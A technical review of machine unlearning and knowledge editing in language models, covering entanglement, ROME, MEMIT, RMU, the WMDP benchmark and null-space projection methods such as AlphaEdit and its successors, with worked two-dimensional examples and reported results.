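# Separating the knowledge to be removed from the knowledge to be kept in a model's weights

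## Why removing one piece of knowledge damages others

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge, without training it again from scratch. The early motive was privacy law, because a person may ask a company to delete her data after a model has memorised it. More recently, developers have wanted language models to lose hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, while staying useful to doctors and programmers. The recurring difficulty is collateral damage to the knowledge that should be kept. Each of a language model's numerical weights helps store many pieces of knowledge, so an edit aimed at one piece usually changes others.

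The facts or abilities that a developer wants to remove are the target knowledge, and everything the model should still know and do afterwards is the retained knowledge. Unlearning algorithms take texts rather than topics as input, so developers supply a forget set to represent the target knowledge and a retain set to represent the rest. Retained knowledge on subjects close to the target, called adjacent knowledge, tends to be damaged most. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides English Wikipedia into three such sets. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text, form the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment form an adjacent set, and all other articles form the retain set. The algorithms train only on the forget and retain sets, so nothing in the procedure protects knowledge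 of the adjacent articles, which are used only for testing.

Researchers compare methods by their retain-forget trade-off, which is how much performance a model loses on the knowledge to be kept at a given level of forgetting. The comparison has to use the same level for every method, because a method can look harmless if it forgets very little.

### A layer that returns a value for a key

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, process each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

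FFN(x) = W σ(W′x)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting the feed-forward layer as a memory made up of individual neurons. Each hidden neuron responds to some pattern in the text, and when it fires, the layer adds that neuron's outgoing weights to its output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this interpretation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole second matrix, W, as the memory, and most later editing methods do the same. In this interpretation, the key is the vector of hidden activations that W receives, and the value is the vector it returns. (Attention layers also have "keys" and "values", but these are unrelated.) When the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key is what W receives at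 the last token, or word fragment, of "Space Needle", and the value carries properties of the building, including its location in Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced a procedure called causal tracing. It ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in three ways: normally, with noise added to the subject's name, and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of restoring feed-forward outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

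### Two keys that overlap

Imagine a layer so small that its keys have two components. The target key is t = (1, 0) and a retained key is r = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Someone wants to change the layer's output for t by some vector d. The plainest way is to add the product of d and t to the matrix:

W_new = W + d tᵀ

This is a rank-one edit, meaning that every row of the change is a multiple of one vector, here t. The output for the target key changes by d × (1×1 + 0×0) = d, as intended. The output for the retained key also changes, by d × (1×0.6 + 0×0.8) = 0.6d, although that fact was meant to stay the same. If the retained key had been (0, 1), at a right angle to the target, its output would not have changed. The unintended change depends only on the angle between the keys, whatever the facts are about.

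The edit that Meng and colleagues use is a little cleverer. They estimate a matrix C from a sample of Wikipedia text, which records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and then turn the edit away from the busy directions:

W_new = W + d (C⁻¹t)ᵀ / (tᵀC⁻¹t)

If C is the identity matrix, this is the plain edit again. Suppose instead that r is a very common key, so that C = I + 9rrᵀ. The retained output now moves by about 0.09d, a large improvement on 0.6d. But a third key, (0, 1), which the plain edit left alone, now moves by −0.64d. In two dimensions there is no room to spare both, and the damage has changed address. (AlphaEdit, a later method, makes the protection exact by allowing only changes that leave protected keys' outputs as they were.)

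Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the real counterpart of that 0.6. For any two keys they define the share of an edit to one that reaches the other:

p(t, r) = tᵀC⁻¹r / tᵀC⁻¹t

After many edits, the shift in a retained fact's value is the sum of each edit's change times p, the overlap between the edited fact and the retained one, so small overlaps can accumulate. When p was computed for every pair among 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, every layer of every model had some overlapping pairs. Most values were near zero, with a long tail of large ones. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky scored above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" scored 1.00 in the first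 layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge, but similar spelling may also contribute. In both pairs, the two names end in the same characters, and a first-layer key taken at the last token of a name can hold little information about the rest of the name.

### Superposition and entanglement

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model stores far more than n pieces of knowledge. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, most of them nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. The evidence for real models was indirect. They contain many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as the hypothesis predicts. The paper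 treats it as much less certain that the exact geometry of the toy networks carries over. The measurements by Hu and colleagues fit the hypothesis reasonably well, including their finding that larger models of the same family store facts with less overlap.

Entanglement is broader than superposition. It is the degree to which target and retained knowledge share weights, activations or processing steps. Superposition is one cause, since a model short of room can store unrelated facts in overlapping directions. The other cause is that some knowledge is related. A model that uses the same understanding of the immune system to answer questions about vaccines and pathogens may have no second copy to keep if the first is removed. More room should reduce accidental overlap but do little about overlap between related knowledge. The idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder was for a long time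 only an intuition, but Wybitul and colleagues have now supported it with a controlled experiment.

### How the standard edits work

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), developed by Meng and colleagues, is a locate-then-edit method. It uses causal tracing to choose a layer, and computes a key by averaging that layer's activations at the subject's last token over about fifty short random prefixes. An optimiser then searches for a value vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". ROME uses the formula above to write the key and value into the matrix.

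A single ROME edit does little harm. Meng and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer remains true. The rate was 78.1% before editing, 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in the model, ROME did not change the field the model gave for the physicist Robert Millikan, but two rival editing methods made it describe him as a medical scientist.

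MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while storing new ones. ROME requires an exact match to the new value, whereas MEMIT uses a least-squares fit, which makes a formula for whole batches possible. With both methods, damage accumulates over repeated edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT edits made one at a time to GPT-J, drawn from a set of 2,000 facts, steadily lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts, as ROME edits had. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), a method for combining the edits of several institutions, still took this problem as its starting point.

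Gradient ascent needs no theory of where facts live. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's error on a text, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise its error on the forget set. Done alone, it wrecks the model, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out, because the reversed updates disrupt unrelated abilities as well. So practitioners add a retain term and minimise

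loss on retain set − λ × loss on forget set

where λ sets how hard to push. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a sense of what the term buys. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, on which a model that never saw the forget set scores 0.614 for general usefulness. Gradient ascent alone took the score to 0.000. With a retain term it was 0.589, but the model failed the benchmark's forgetting test, a statistical comparison with the model that never saw those authors. They also put ROME to work as an unlearning method, redirecting every forget-set question to the word "dummy". That passed the forgetting test, and usefulness fell to 0.153.

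RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) acts on activations. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, texts from the forget set produce activations pointing in a random direction, while texts from the retain set produce the activations they always did:

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the edited model's activations at that layer, h₀ is the original model's activations, u is the random direction, c is how far to push along it, and α is the weight on the retain term. The method changes only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it. Later layers then receive noise in place of the information about biology they used to receive.

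Researchers usually test RMU on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself could help attackers. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the components and still be unable to combine them.

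Li and colleagues also report results for CUT, a method related to RMU that steers activations from "expert" towards "novice" instead of in a random direction. On the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr, it lowered the biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, however, scores on the related subjects of introductory virology and computer security fell heavily, though college biology held up. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the method no way to distinguish hazardous virology from the rest. Li and colleagues had collected biology and security texts to use as a retain set, but found that CUT did better without them, because training on text too similar to the target knowledge restores that knowledge.

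### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it, because knowledge can be kept out of the output (suppression) without being taken out of the weights (removal). Suppression may be enough for a company that serves a model only through its own interface, but it is much less useful once outsiders can download the weights or fine-tune them.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the edits had removed the knowledge. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance on the edited models. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer got one from the original model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on the edited models.

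A harsher test, relearning, trains the edited model further and measures how quickly the target knowledge returns. Since training can teach facts as well as uncover them, a careful version trains on some of the target facts and tests the model on others that can't be inferred from them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy from models edited with gradient ascent, RMU or training on incorrect facts, which suggests that these methods had not removed the knowledge. The figure applies to knowledge learned in pretraining and to edits that kept the model good at other tasks, which is the case developers care about.

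Smaller experiments suggest that an edit can be shallow. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), direct training on an edited-out secret restored it in one to three steps, compared with two steps for a model that had never been edited. Fifty steps of training on other material did not restore it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), however, unrelated training did revive erased concepts, and the weights moved back along the path the erasure had taken. Both papers used controlled set-ups, so it is unclear which better predicts how large models behave, but Barez and colleagues cite several cases of unrelated training reviving removed knowledge in language models.

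Fact editing has the same weakness. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes the success of ROME and MEMIT to what it calls overattention, in which the edit makes the attention layers stop retrieving the old fact but leaves that fact in place. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reproduces suppression in a tiny network, where restoring a single number partly exposes a hidden feature, but does not claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

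*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six unlearning methods and concluded that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable by giving extra emphasis to a prompt's keywords, or to make the model forget far too much. Shared weights would explain this, because an edit strong enough to remove the target knowledge would also change weights that other knowledge depends on, while an edit light enough to spare that other knowledge would leave most of the target in place.

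### Replacing a fact, removing an example, removing a capability

How much separation a developer needs depends on what is to go, and the literature often uses "unlearning" for quite different jobs.

Replacing a fact has the loosest requirements because success is judged by the model's outputs. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should answer "Rome" however the question is worded, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same. Whether the old answer remains somewhere in the weights hardly matters when the aim is to correct an error, but it matters a great deal if that answer was private, such as someone's home address.

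Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, distinguish the other two jobs by the kind of model each should produce. Untraining removes the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, so the result should resemble a model trained on everything else. Such a model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly, because it learned the same thing from other examples. If a forget set contains two circles and the remaining data contain many more, the model should still recognise circles after perfect untraining. Untraining has to remove only what the model learned from the forget set alone. If the model memorised an odd example and learned nothing else from it, untraining can remove that example's influence without damaging other knowledge.

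In its narrower sense, unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. The edited model should match one that never saw any example of that concept or behaviour, so the edit must generalise from the sample to unlisted cases. Separation is hardest in this kind of unlearning. Removing hazardous biology, for example, requires an edit that covers the target broadly but leaves medicine intact, even though neither the forget set nor the retain set precisely defines the boundary between them. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that some general capabilities have no well-defined set of training examples, which leaves no reference model to aim for. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge that was rightly kept.

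The goal of the removal also determines which test is informative. Privacy researchers often test whether an attacker can tell that a given text was in the training data. This test suits untraining, but a model can pass it on every text in the forget set and still explain how to culture a pathogen.

For any of these jobs, a developer can try to separate the target knowledge from the retained knowledge in three ways. The first is to restrict the directions in which an edit to the trained model can move its weights. The second is to change how the model is described before editing it. Neurons and raw weights may be poor units, so a method can rewrite activations or weight matrices as parts that each serve fewer purposes, then change only the parts that belong to the target. The third is to steer the target knowledge into designated weights during training and delete those weights later. This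 is only possible for knowledge the developer identified as something that might need to be removed before the model learned it.

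## Projecting an edit away from protected knowledge: AlphaEdit

ROME and MEMIT steer an edit away from the directions that ordinary keys use most, but they still disturb an old fact when storing a new one lowers the total error by more than the disturbance raises it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) rules this out. It finds the directions that the protected keys occupy and confines every edit to the remaining directions. The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and should learn each new one without disrupting the earlier ones.

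In theory, the projection protects retained knowledge completely. Experiments from 2026 found much weaker protection, and they suggest that other parts of AlphaEdit account for much of its effect.

### From a penalty to a constraint

Write the retained keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀, and the values that the layer returns for them as the columns of V₀, so that WK₀ = V₀. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys of the edited facts and their new values. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

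‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The K₁ term is the error on the new facts and the K₀ term is the error on the old ones, so the solution is a compromise between them. AlphaEdit drops the K₀ term and requires ΔK₀ = 0 instead. The old outputs then stay exactly as they were, however large Δ is:

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀ = V₀

The null space of the retained keys is the set of directions in which Δ can act without breaking this requirement. Any weighted sum of retained keys is also protected, because matrix multiplication is linear. If every key that a text produces at that layer is protected, the rest of the network receives the same input as before the edit.

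Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from a sample. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia and record their keys as the columns of K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix has only as many rows and columns as a key has components, far fewer than 100,000, and its null space is the same as that of K₀. (If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying by x gives ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so x is at a right angle to every sampled key.)
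3. Take the singular value decomposition K₀K₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions. Each has a number in Λ, its singular value, which is the sum of the squares of the sampled keys' components along it. A value of zero means that no sampled key uses the direction.
4. Keep the directions whose singular values are no higher than 0.01, put them side by side in a matrix Û, and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes the part of it that lies along the discarded directions.
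5. Replace Δ with ΔP, which can act only along the directions kept, and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The term ‖ΔP‖² is a regulariser, a penalty on the size of the update. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so the last term, the history term, discourages a new edit from undoing them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔP (K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I) = R K₁ᵀP

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the wanted outputs and the present ones. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the update in closed form:

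ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT's formula for repeated edits is similar, but it lacks P and has K₀K₀ᵀ in place of I. Since P depends only on the retained keys, AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

### The two keys again

In the earlier example, the target key was t = (1, 0) and the retained key was r = (0.6, 0.8). The plain edit changed the target's output by d, as intended, and the retained output by 0.6d. To protect r exactly, take P = I − rrᵀ, which gives Pt = (0.64, −0.48). Leaving the regulariser aside for a moment, the smallest edit that still changes the target's output by d is

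d (Pt)ᵀ / (tᵀPt) = d (1, −0.75)

The retained output now changes by d × (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0. The edit is also larger, because the vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, compared with 1 for the plain edit's vector. In general, the length is 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. At a cosine of 0.99, the edit has to be about 7 times as large as the plain one.

Suppose the model also relies on the key (0, 1), which is not in the sample. The plain edit did not change that key's output, but the projected edit shifts it by −0.75d. The projection protects the keys in the sample and can increase the change in outputs for keys outside it. Adding (0, 1) to the sample would leave no possible edit, because the two retained keys would span the whole plane and P would be zero.

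Some keys in real models seem to be nearly parallel, judging by the largest overlaps Hu and colleagues found, although their measure is not a plain cosine. If related facts tend to have similar keys, the projected edit will be largest where the target has close neighbours.

The regulariser limits this growth, at a price. With a weight λ on ‖ΔP‖², the target's output changes by

d × s / (λ + s), where s = tᵀPt = 1 − c²

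With λ = 1, the edit achieves 39% of the intended change at a cosine of 0.6, but only 2% at a cosine of 0.99. These percentages apply only to this example because real keys have other lengths, but in general a regularised edit stays small and mostly fails when the target lies almost entirely within the protected directions.

### What the threshold gives away

AlphaEdit would be unable to edit most models if it used an exact null space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, which means that the sampled keys have some component in every direction. Any nonzero change to the weights would therefore alter the output for at least one of them. The threshold of 0.01 avoids this problem by treating directions in which the keys have only small components as part of the null space.

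Suppose the sample in the two-key example also includes a short key at a right angle to r, (0.064, −0.048), whose length is 0.08. Its direction has a singular value of 0.08² = 0.0064, which is below the threshold, so the method treats the direction as free. The edit d(1, −0.75) then shifts this key's output by 0.1d, even though the key was in the sample.

How much can leak in this way? Along each direction that the method keeps, the squared change in the sampled outputs is the squared size of the update times the singular value, and no singular value there exceeds the threshold τ. Therefore

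‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ ‖ΔP‖²

The inequality also holds for the sum of many edits. So when the null space is approximate, the size of the accumulated update matters again, and keeping it small limits the damage to the sampled knowledge.

### The results of 2024

Fang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights. They made 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100, without resetting the model between batches. Most published comparisons use CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, such as the claim that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania.

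Papers on model editing often report three scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model prefers the new answer to the old one, and generalisation is the same measure for paraphrased prompts. Specificity is how often the model still prefers the true answer for neighbouring subjects, which the edits should not affect. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for efficacy and 94.2% for generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. The efficacy gap was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already scored 98.6%.

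Specificity is the most relevant score for separation. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 61.4% for the best rival, RECT, which trims each update. The unedited model had scored 89.5%, so editing with AlphaEdit lost about 22 points. Either the sample did not fully cover the neighbouring facts, or the protection was not exact, or both.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the sample is part of the reason. When Fang and colleagues computed K₀ from a tenth of the data, efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell only to 95.2%, but specificity fell to 56.1%. The missing key (0, 1) caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

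The results for general ability looked better. On six language tasks, the edited Llama-3-8B kept its original scores through 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with the rival methods approached zero after 2,000. Fang and colleagues also had GPT-2 XL continue a sentence about getting to Lower Assam. After MEMIT's edits, the model repeated "Marine" over and over, but after AlphaEdit's edits, it wrote fluently about "Bari, the capital of Romania".

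The AlphaEdit paper also reports adding the projection to three other editing methods, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, with average gains of 28% in editing scores and 43% in general ability. These gains are the most direct evidence that the projection itself was responsible for AlphaEdit's results.

All of these scores concern replacement, so high efficacy is no evidence of removal.

### Leakage that grows with every edit

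Liu and colleagues measured the quantity that AlphaEdit should hold at zero. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and tracked

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where Δ is the sum of all the edits so far. They call this quantity knowledge leakage. It was above zero, it grew as the edits accumulated, and it was often larger than for MEMIT, which makes no promise of exact protection. This held for AlphaEdit both with and without its history term.

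The history term is meant to protect earlier edits, but it also preserves general ability. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with the term and zero without it. The MMLU score was 59.8% with the term and 10.0% without. They argue that, without the term, successive edits repeatedly push the weights in overlapping directions, so the total change grows very large. They prove that the term makes the accumulated change smaller, assuming edits don't pull against one another. This fits the inequality above, since a smaller accumulated update has less to leak.

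Their own method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection and puts back the penalty that AlphaEdit had dropped:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁ ‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖²

BetaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues compared it with AlphaEdit and MEMIT, giving all three methods a history term. They used a stricter form of efficacy, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. After 5,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 89.0% for BetaEdit, 87.1% for MEMIT and zero for AlphaEdit. The methods ranked similarly on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was still 73.2% for BetaEdit but zero for the other two.

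MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit even though it has no projection or theoretical guarantee, only a penalty on disturbing K₀ and a memory of past edits. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 82.6% after 10,000 edits, compared with 27.2% for MEMIT.

The effect of removing parts of BetaEdit also depended on the model. On Llama-3-8B, removing either the leakage penalty or the protection of past edits reduced efficacy after 5,000 edits to zero. On GPT-J, neither removal lowered it by as much as a point. A very small penalty strength, λ₁, let the model collapse, and a very large one blocked the edits.

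BetaEdit doesn't escape collateral damage either. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its specificity was 10.2%, against 21.8% for the unedited model. (These figures are low throughout because the stricter test also applies to neighbouring facts.)

### Separating the projection from the regulariser

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, varied AlphaEdit's ingredients one at a time, in runs of about 1,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B.

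Yang and colleagues began with the projector, P. Under the default threshold, only a few dozen directions had singular values high enough for the method to protect them, so P was almost the identity matrix and barely changed the edits. An exact null space would permit no edits, but the approximate one that AlphaEdit uses permits almost any edit. When they switched the projector off and left everything else in place, efficacy, generalisation and specificity stayed nearly the same across most settings of the regulariser.

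Next they held the projector fixed and varied λ, the weight on the regulariser. At 0.00001 the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. At 0.0001 the size of the updates spiked from time to time, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. The regulariser seems to serve mainly to keep the updates bounded, since the exact value of λ made little difference within the safe range. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B, 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's text gives 0.81 points as the maximum for all three models, but its figures for Qwen exceed that.

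When Yang and colleagues lowered AlphaEdit's threshold from its default so that P removed more directions, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The two-key example predicts this result. As the protected directions include more of the target key, s = tᵀPt shrinks, and a regularised edit achieves less of the intended change. The directions that carry retained knowledge also carry part of what the edit needs, so a method that blocks whole directions can protect that knowledge better only by weakening the edit.

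This is strong evidence about the default settings, but it doesn't show that projection is useless. The comparison with the projector switched off covered the three editing scores but not general ability, where Fang and colleagues had reported their largest gains from adding the projection to other methods. The two results are hard to reconcile, though differences in the methods, models and number of edits may explain part of the difference.

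FisherEdit, the replacement that Yang and colleagues propose, drops the projector and makes the regulariser more selective. It minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

where F_ij measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight in row i and column j. The method estimates it by running the model on 1,000 MMLU questions and averaging the squared gradient of the error with respect to that weight. For small changes, the sum approximates how far the edited model's predictions drift from the original's. AlphaEdit protects directions that retained keys use, whether or not the outputs matter much. A Fisher penalty makes an individual weight expensive to change if predictions depend on it, and leaves no direction entirely closed.

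The improvement is modest. The average of the three scores rose from 87.7 to 88.8 on Llama-3-8B, from 76.8 to 79.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.7 to 84.1 on Olmo-3-7B. Part of the gain came from leaving AlphaEdit's regulariser untuned. With the best value that Yang and colleagues tried, FisherEdit's lead on Llama-3-8B shrank to 0.3 points.

It is also unclear whether the new penalty separates knowledge better on that model. Over three runs with the edits in different orders, specificity was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's repeatable gain was in generalisation, where it scored 92.7% against AlphaEdit's 90.2%. But replacing F with equal weights lowered specificity by about three points, and FisherEdit's scores held steady on a programming test and a graduate-level science test where AlphaEdit's dropped noticeably. FisherEdit also takes much less time to prepare, with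 18 minutes to compute the sensitivities compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's projector.

### Longer runs and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran the original experiments with the published code. At 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were close to the original values on all three models. On Llama-3-8B, for example, specificity was 69.0%, compared with the 67.9% reported by Fang and colleagues.

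The generated text was much worse than in the original paper. On Llama-3-8B, a score that compares generated text with a reference article was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper, and the edited models wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the code that generates text in batches. Fixing it largely restored the scores of the unedited models, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. They could not establish whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem. If the edits did, then efficacy and specificity can be high even when a model no longer writes properly, because they only compare the probabilities of two answers.

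Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on five newer models. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8% and a specificity of 80.0%, down from 84.0%, and fairly well on two small Llama 3.2 models. It failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-2, where efficacy stayed below 50%. They suspect that the architectures are the cause. Phi-3 merges matrices that the code handles separately, and Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output, so a change to the weights no longer has the effect assumed in the formula. Rescaling would explain failed edits better than lost protection, because an output that the edit leaves unchanged is still unchanged after rescaling.

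Then they extended the runs to 10,000 edits. Efficacy on CounterFact was as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Choosing at random between the old and new answers would give an efficacy of about 50%. The recoveries at 10,000 edits are strange, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's is genuine. GPT-J's drop at 5,000 edits may be the doubtful result instead, because Liu and colleagues used a stricter test and measured an efficacy of 95.9% for the same model and number of edits.

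The decline in Llama-3-8B's general ability is easier to believe because it shows up across several tasks. Over the 10,000 edits, its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar. The model's score on it dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

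### Updating the null space

AlphaEdit computes its projector before the first edit and never changes it, so only the history term protects facts that the method itself has written. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector instead. After each edit, their method finds the part of the new keys that still lies in the free directions, describes it by a set of perpendicular vectors Q, and removes it:

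P_new = P − QQᵀ

Later edits then can't disturb the new fact, except through small components that the method discards for numerical stability. Lyu and colleagues checked this on the first 100 facts they edited into Llama-3-8B. After 2,000 edits, accuracy on those facts had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and 2% under EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, efficacy was 98.3% for EvoEdit and 66.8% for AlphaEdit. EvoEdit's specificity was 63.9%, better than AlphaEdit's 51.8% but far below the unedited model's.

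Projection seems to protect past edits better than it protects pretrained knowledge. A plausible reason is that the keys of past edits are known exactly and number in the thousands, whereas pretrained knowledge is vast, is represented only by a sample, and involves every direction. Even so, each protected edit can use up one of a layer's fixed number of directions.

Protecting past edits also depends on their keys being distinct. In CounterFact, nearly every edit has its own subject, and the methods read the key at the subject's last token. When Liu and colleagues instead read it at the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is", the keys of different edits overlapped heavily. Even with the history term, efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000. They expect similar trouble when many edits share one subject. Erasing everything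 a model knows about one person would require many such edits.

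## Removing shared directions from a forgetting update

AlphaEdit computes its change to a matrix from a formula. Most unlearning methods train the model through many small gradient steps, and any of those steps can disturb retained knowledge. Several recent methods compute the update that would make the model forget, reduce or remove the part shared with retained knowledge, and apply the rest. They differ in how they identify the shared part, and researchers have run relearning tests on only some of them.

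### Holding the retain loss level

Let L_f be the loss that a method lowers in order to forget. (For gradient ascent, it is the ordinary error on the forget set with its sign reversed.) Let L_r be the error on the retain set. The gradients g_f and g_r list how fast each loss changes with each weight. For a small change Δ to the weights θ,

L_r(θ + Δ) ≈ L_r(θ) + g_r · Δ

To this first-order approximation, the retain loss stays level if Δ is at a right angle to g_r.

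*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to many retain examples at once. To keep the loss unchanged on every example, Δ must be perpendicular to each example's gradient, and so to every weighted sum of those gradients. These sums form the retain-gradient subspace. The paper's method, GU, has four steps.

1. Compute gradients on small batches of retain text.
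2. Turn them into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k. Each new gradient loses its components along the vectors already in the list, and the remainder joins the list if it is large enough.
3. Split the forgetting gradient into a part inside the subspace, g_∥ = Σ (u_i · g_f) u_i, and a part orthogonal to it, g_⊥ = g_f − g_∥.
4. Discard g_∥ and move the weights by −η g_⊥, where η is the step size. An ordinary training step on the retain set can accompany this one.

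For example, a model with two weights might have a retain gradient g_r = (1, 2) and a forget gradient g_f = (2, −6). The unfiltered step −η g_f raises the retain loss by 10η and lowers the forget loss by 40η. The part of g_f orthogonal to g_r is g_⊥ = (4, −2). The step −η g_⊥ leaves the retain loss unchanged, because 1×4 − 2×2 = 0, and lowers the forget loss by 20η, half as much as the unfiltered step.

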